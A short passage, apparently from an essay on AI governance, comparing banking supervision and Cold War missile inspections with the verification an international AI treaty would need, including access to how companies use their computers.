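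Voluntary rules can become binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks before legislation made it compulsory. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites after 1987, although they trusted each other less than any two AI companies do. But missiles were easier to inspect, because inspectors could count them and they did not become more powerful in storage. An AI model can improve through a software change that inspectors cannot see from outside, so an AI treaty would require access to what companies do with their computers as well as to the buildings that house them.
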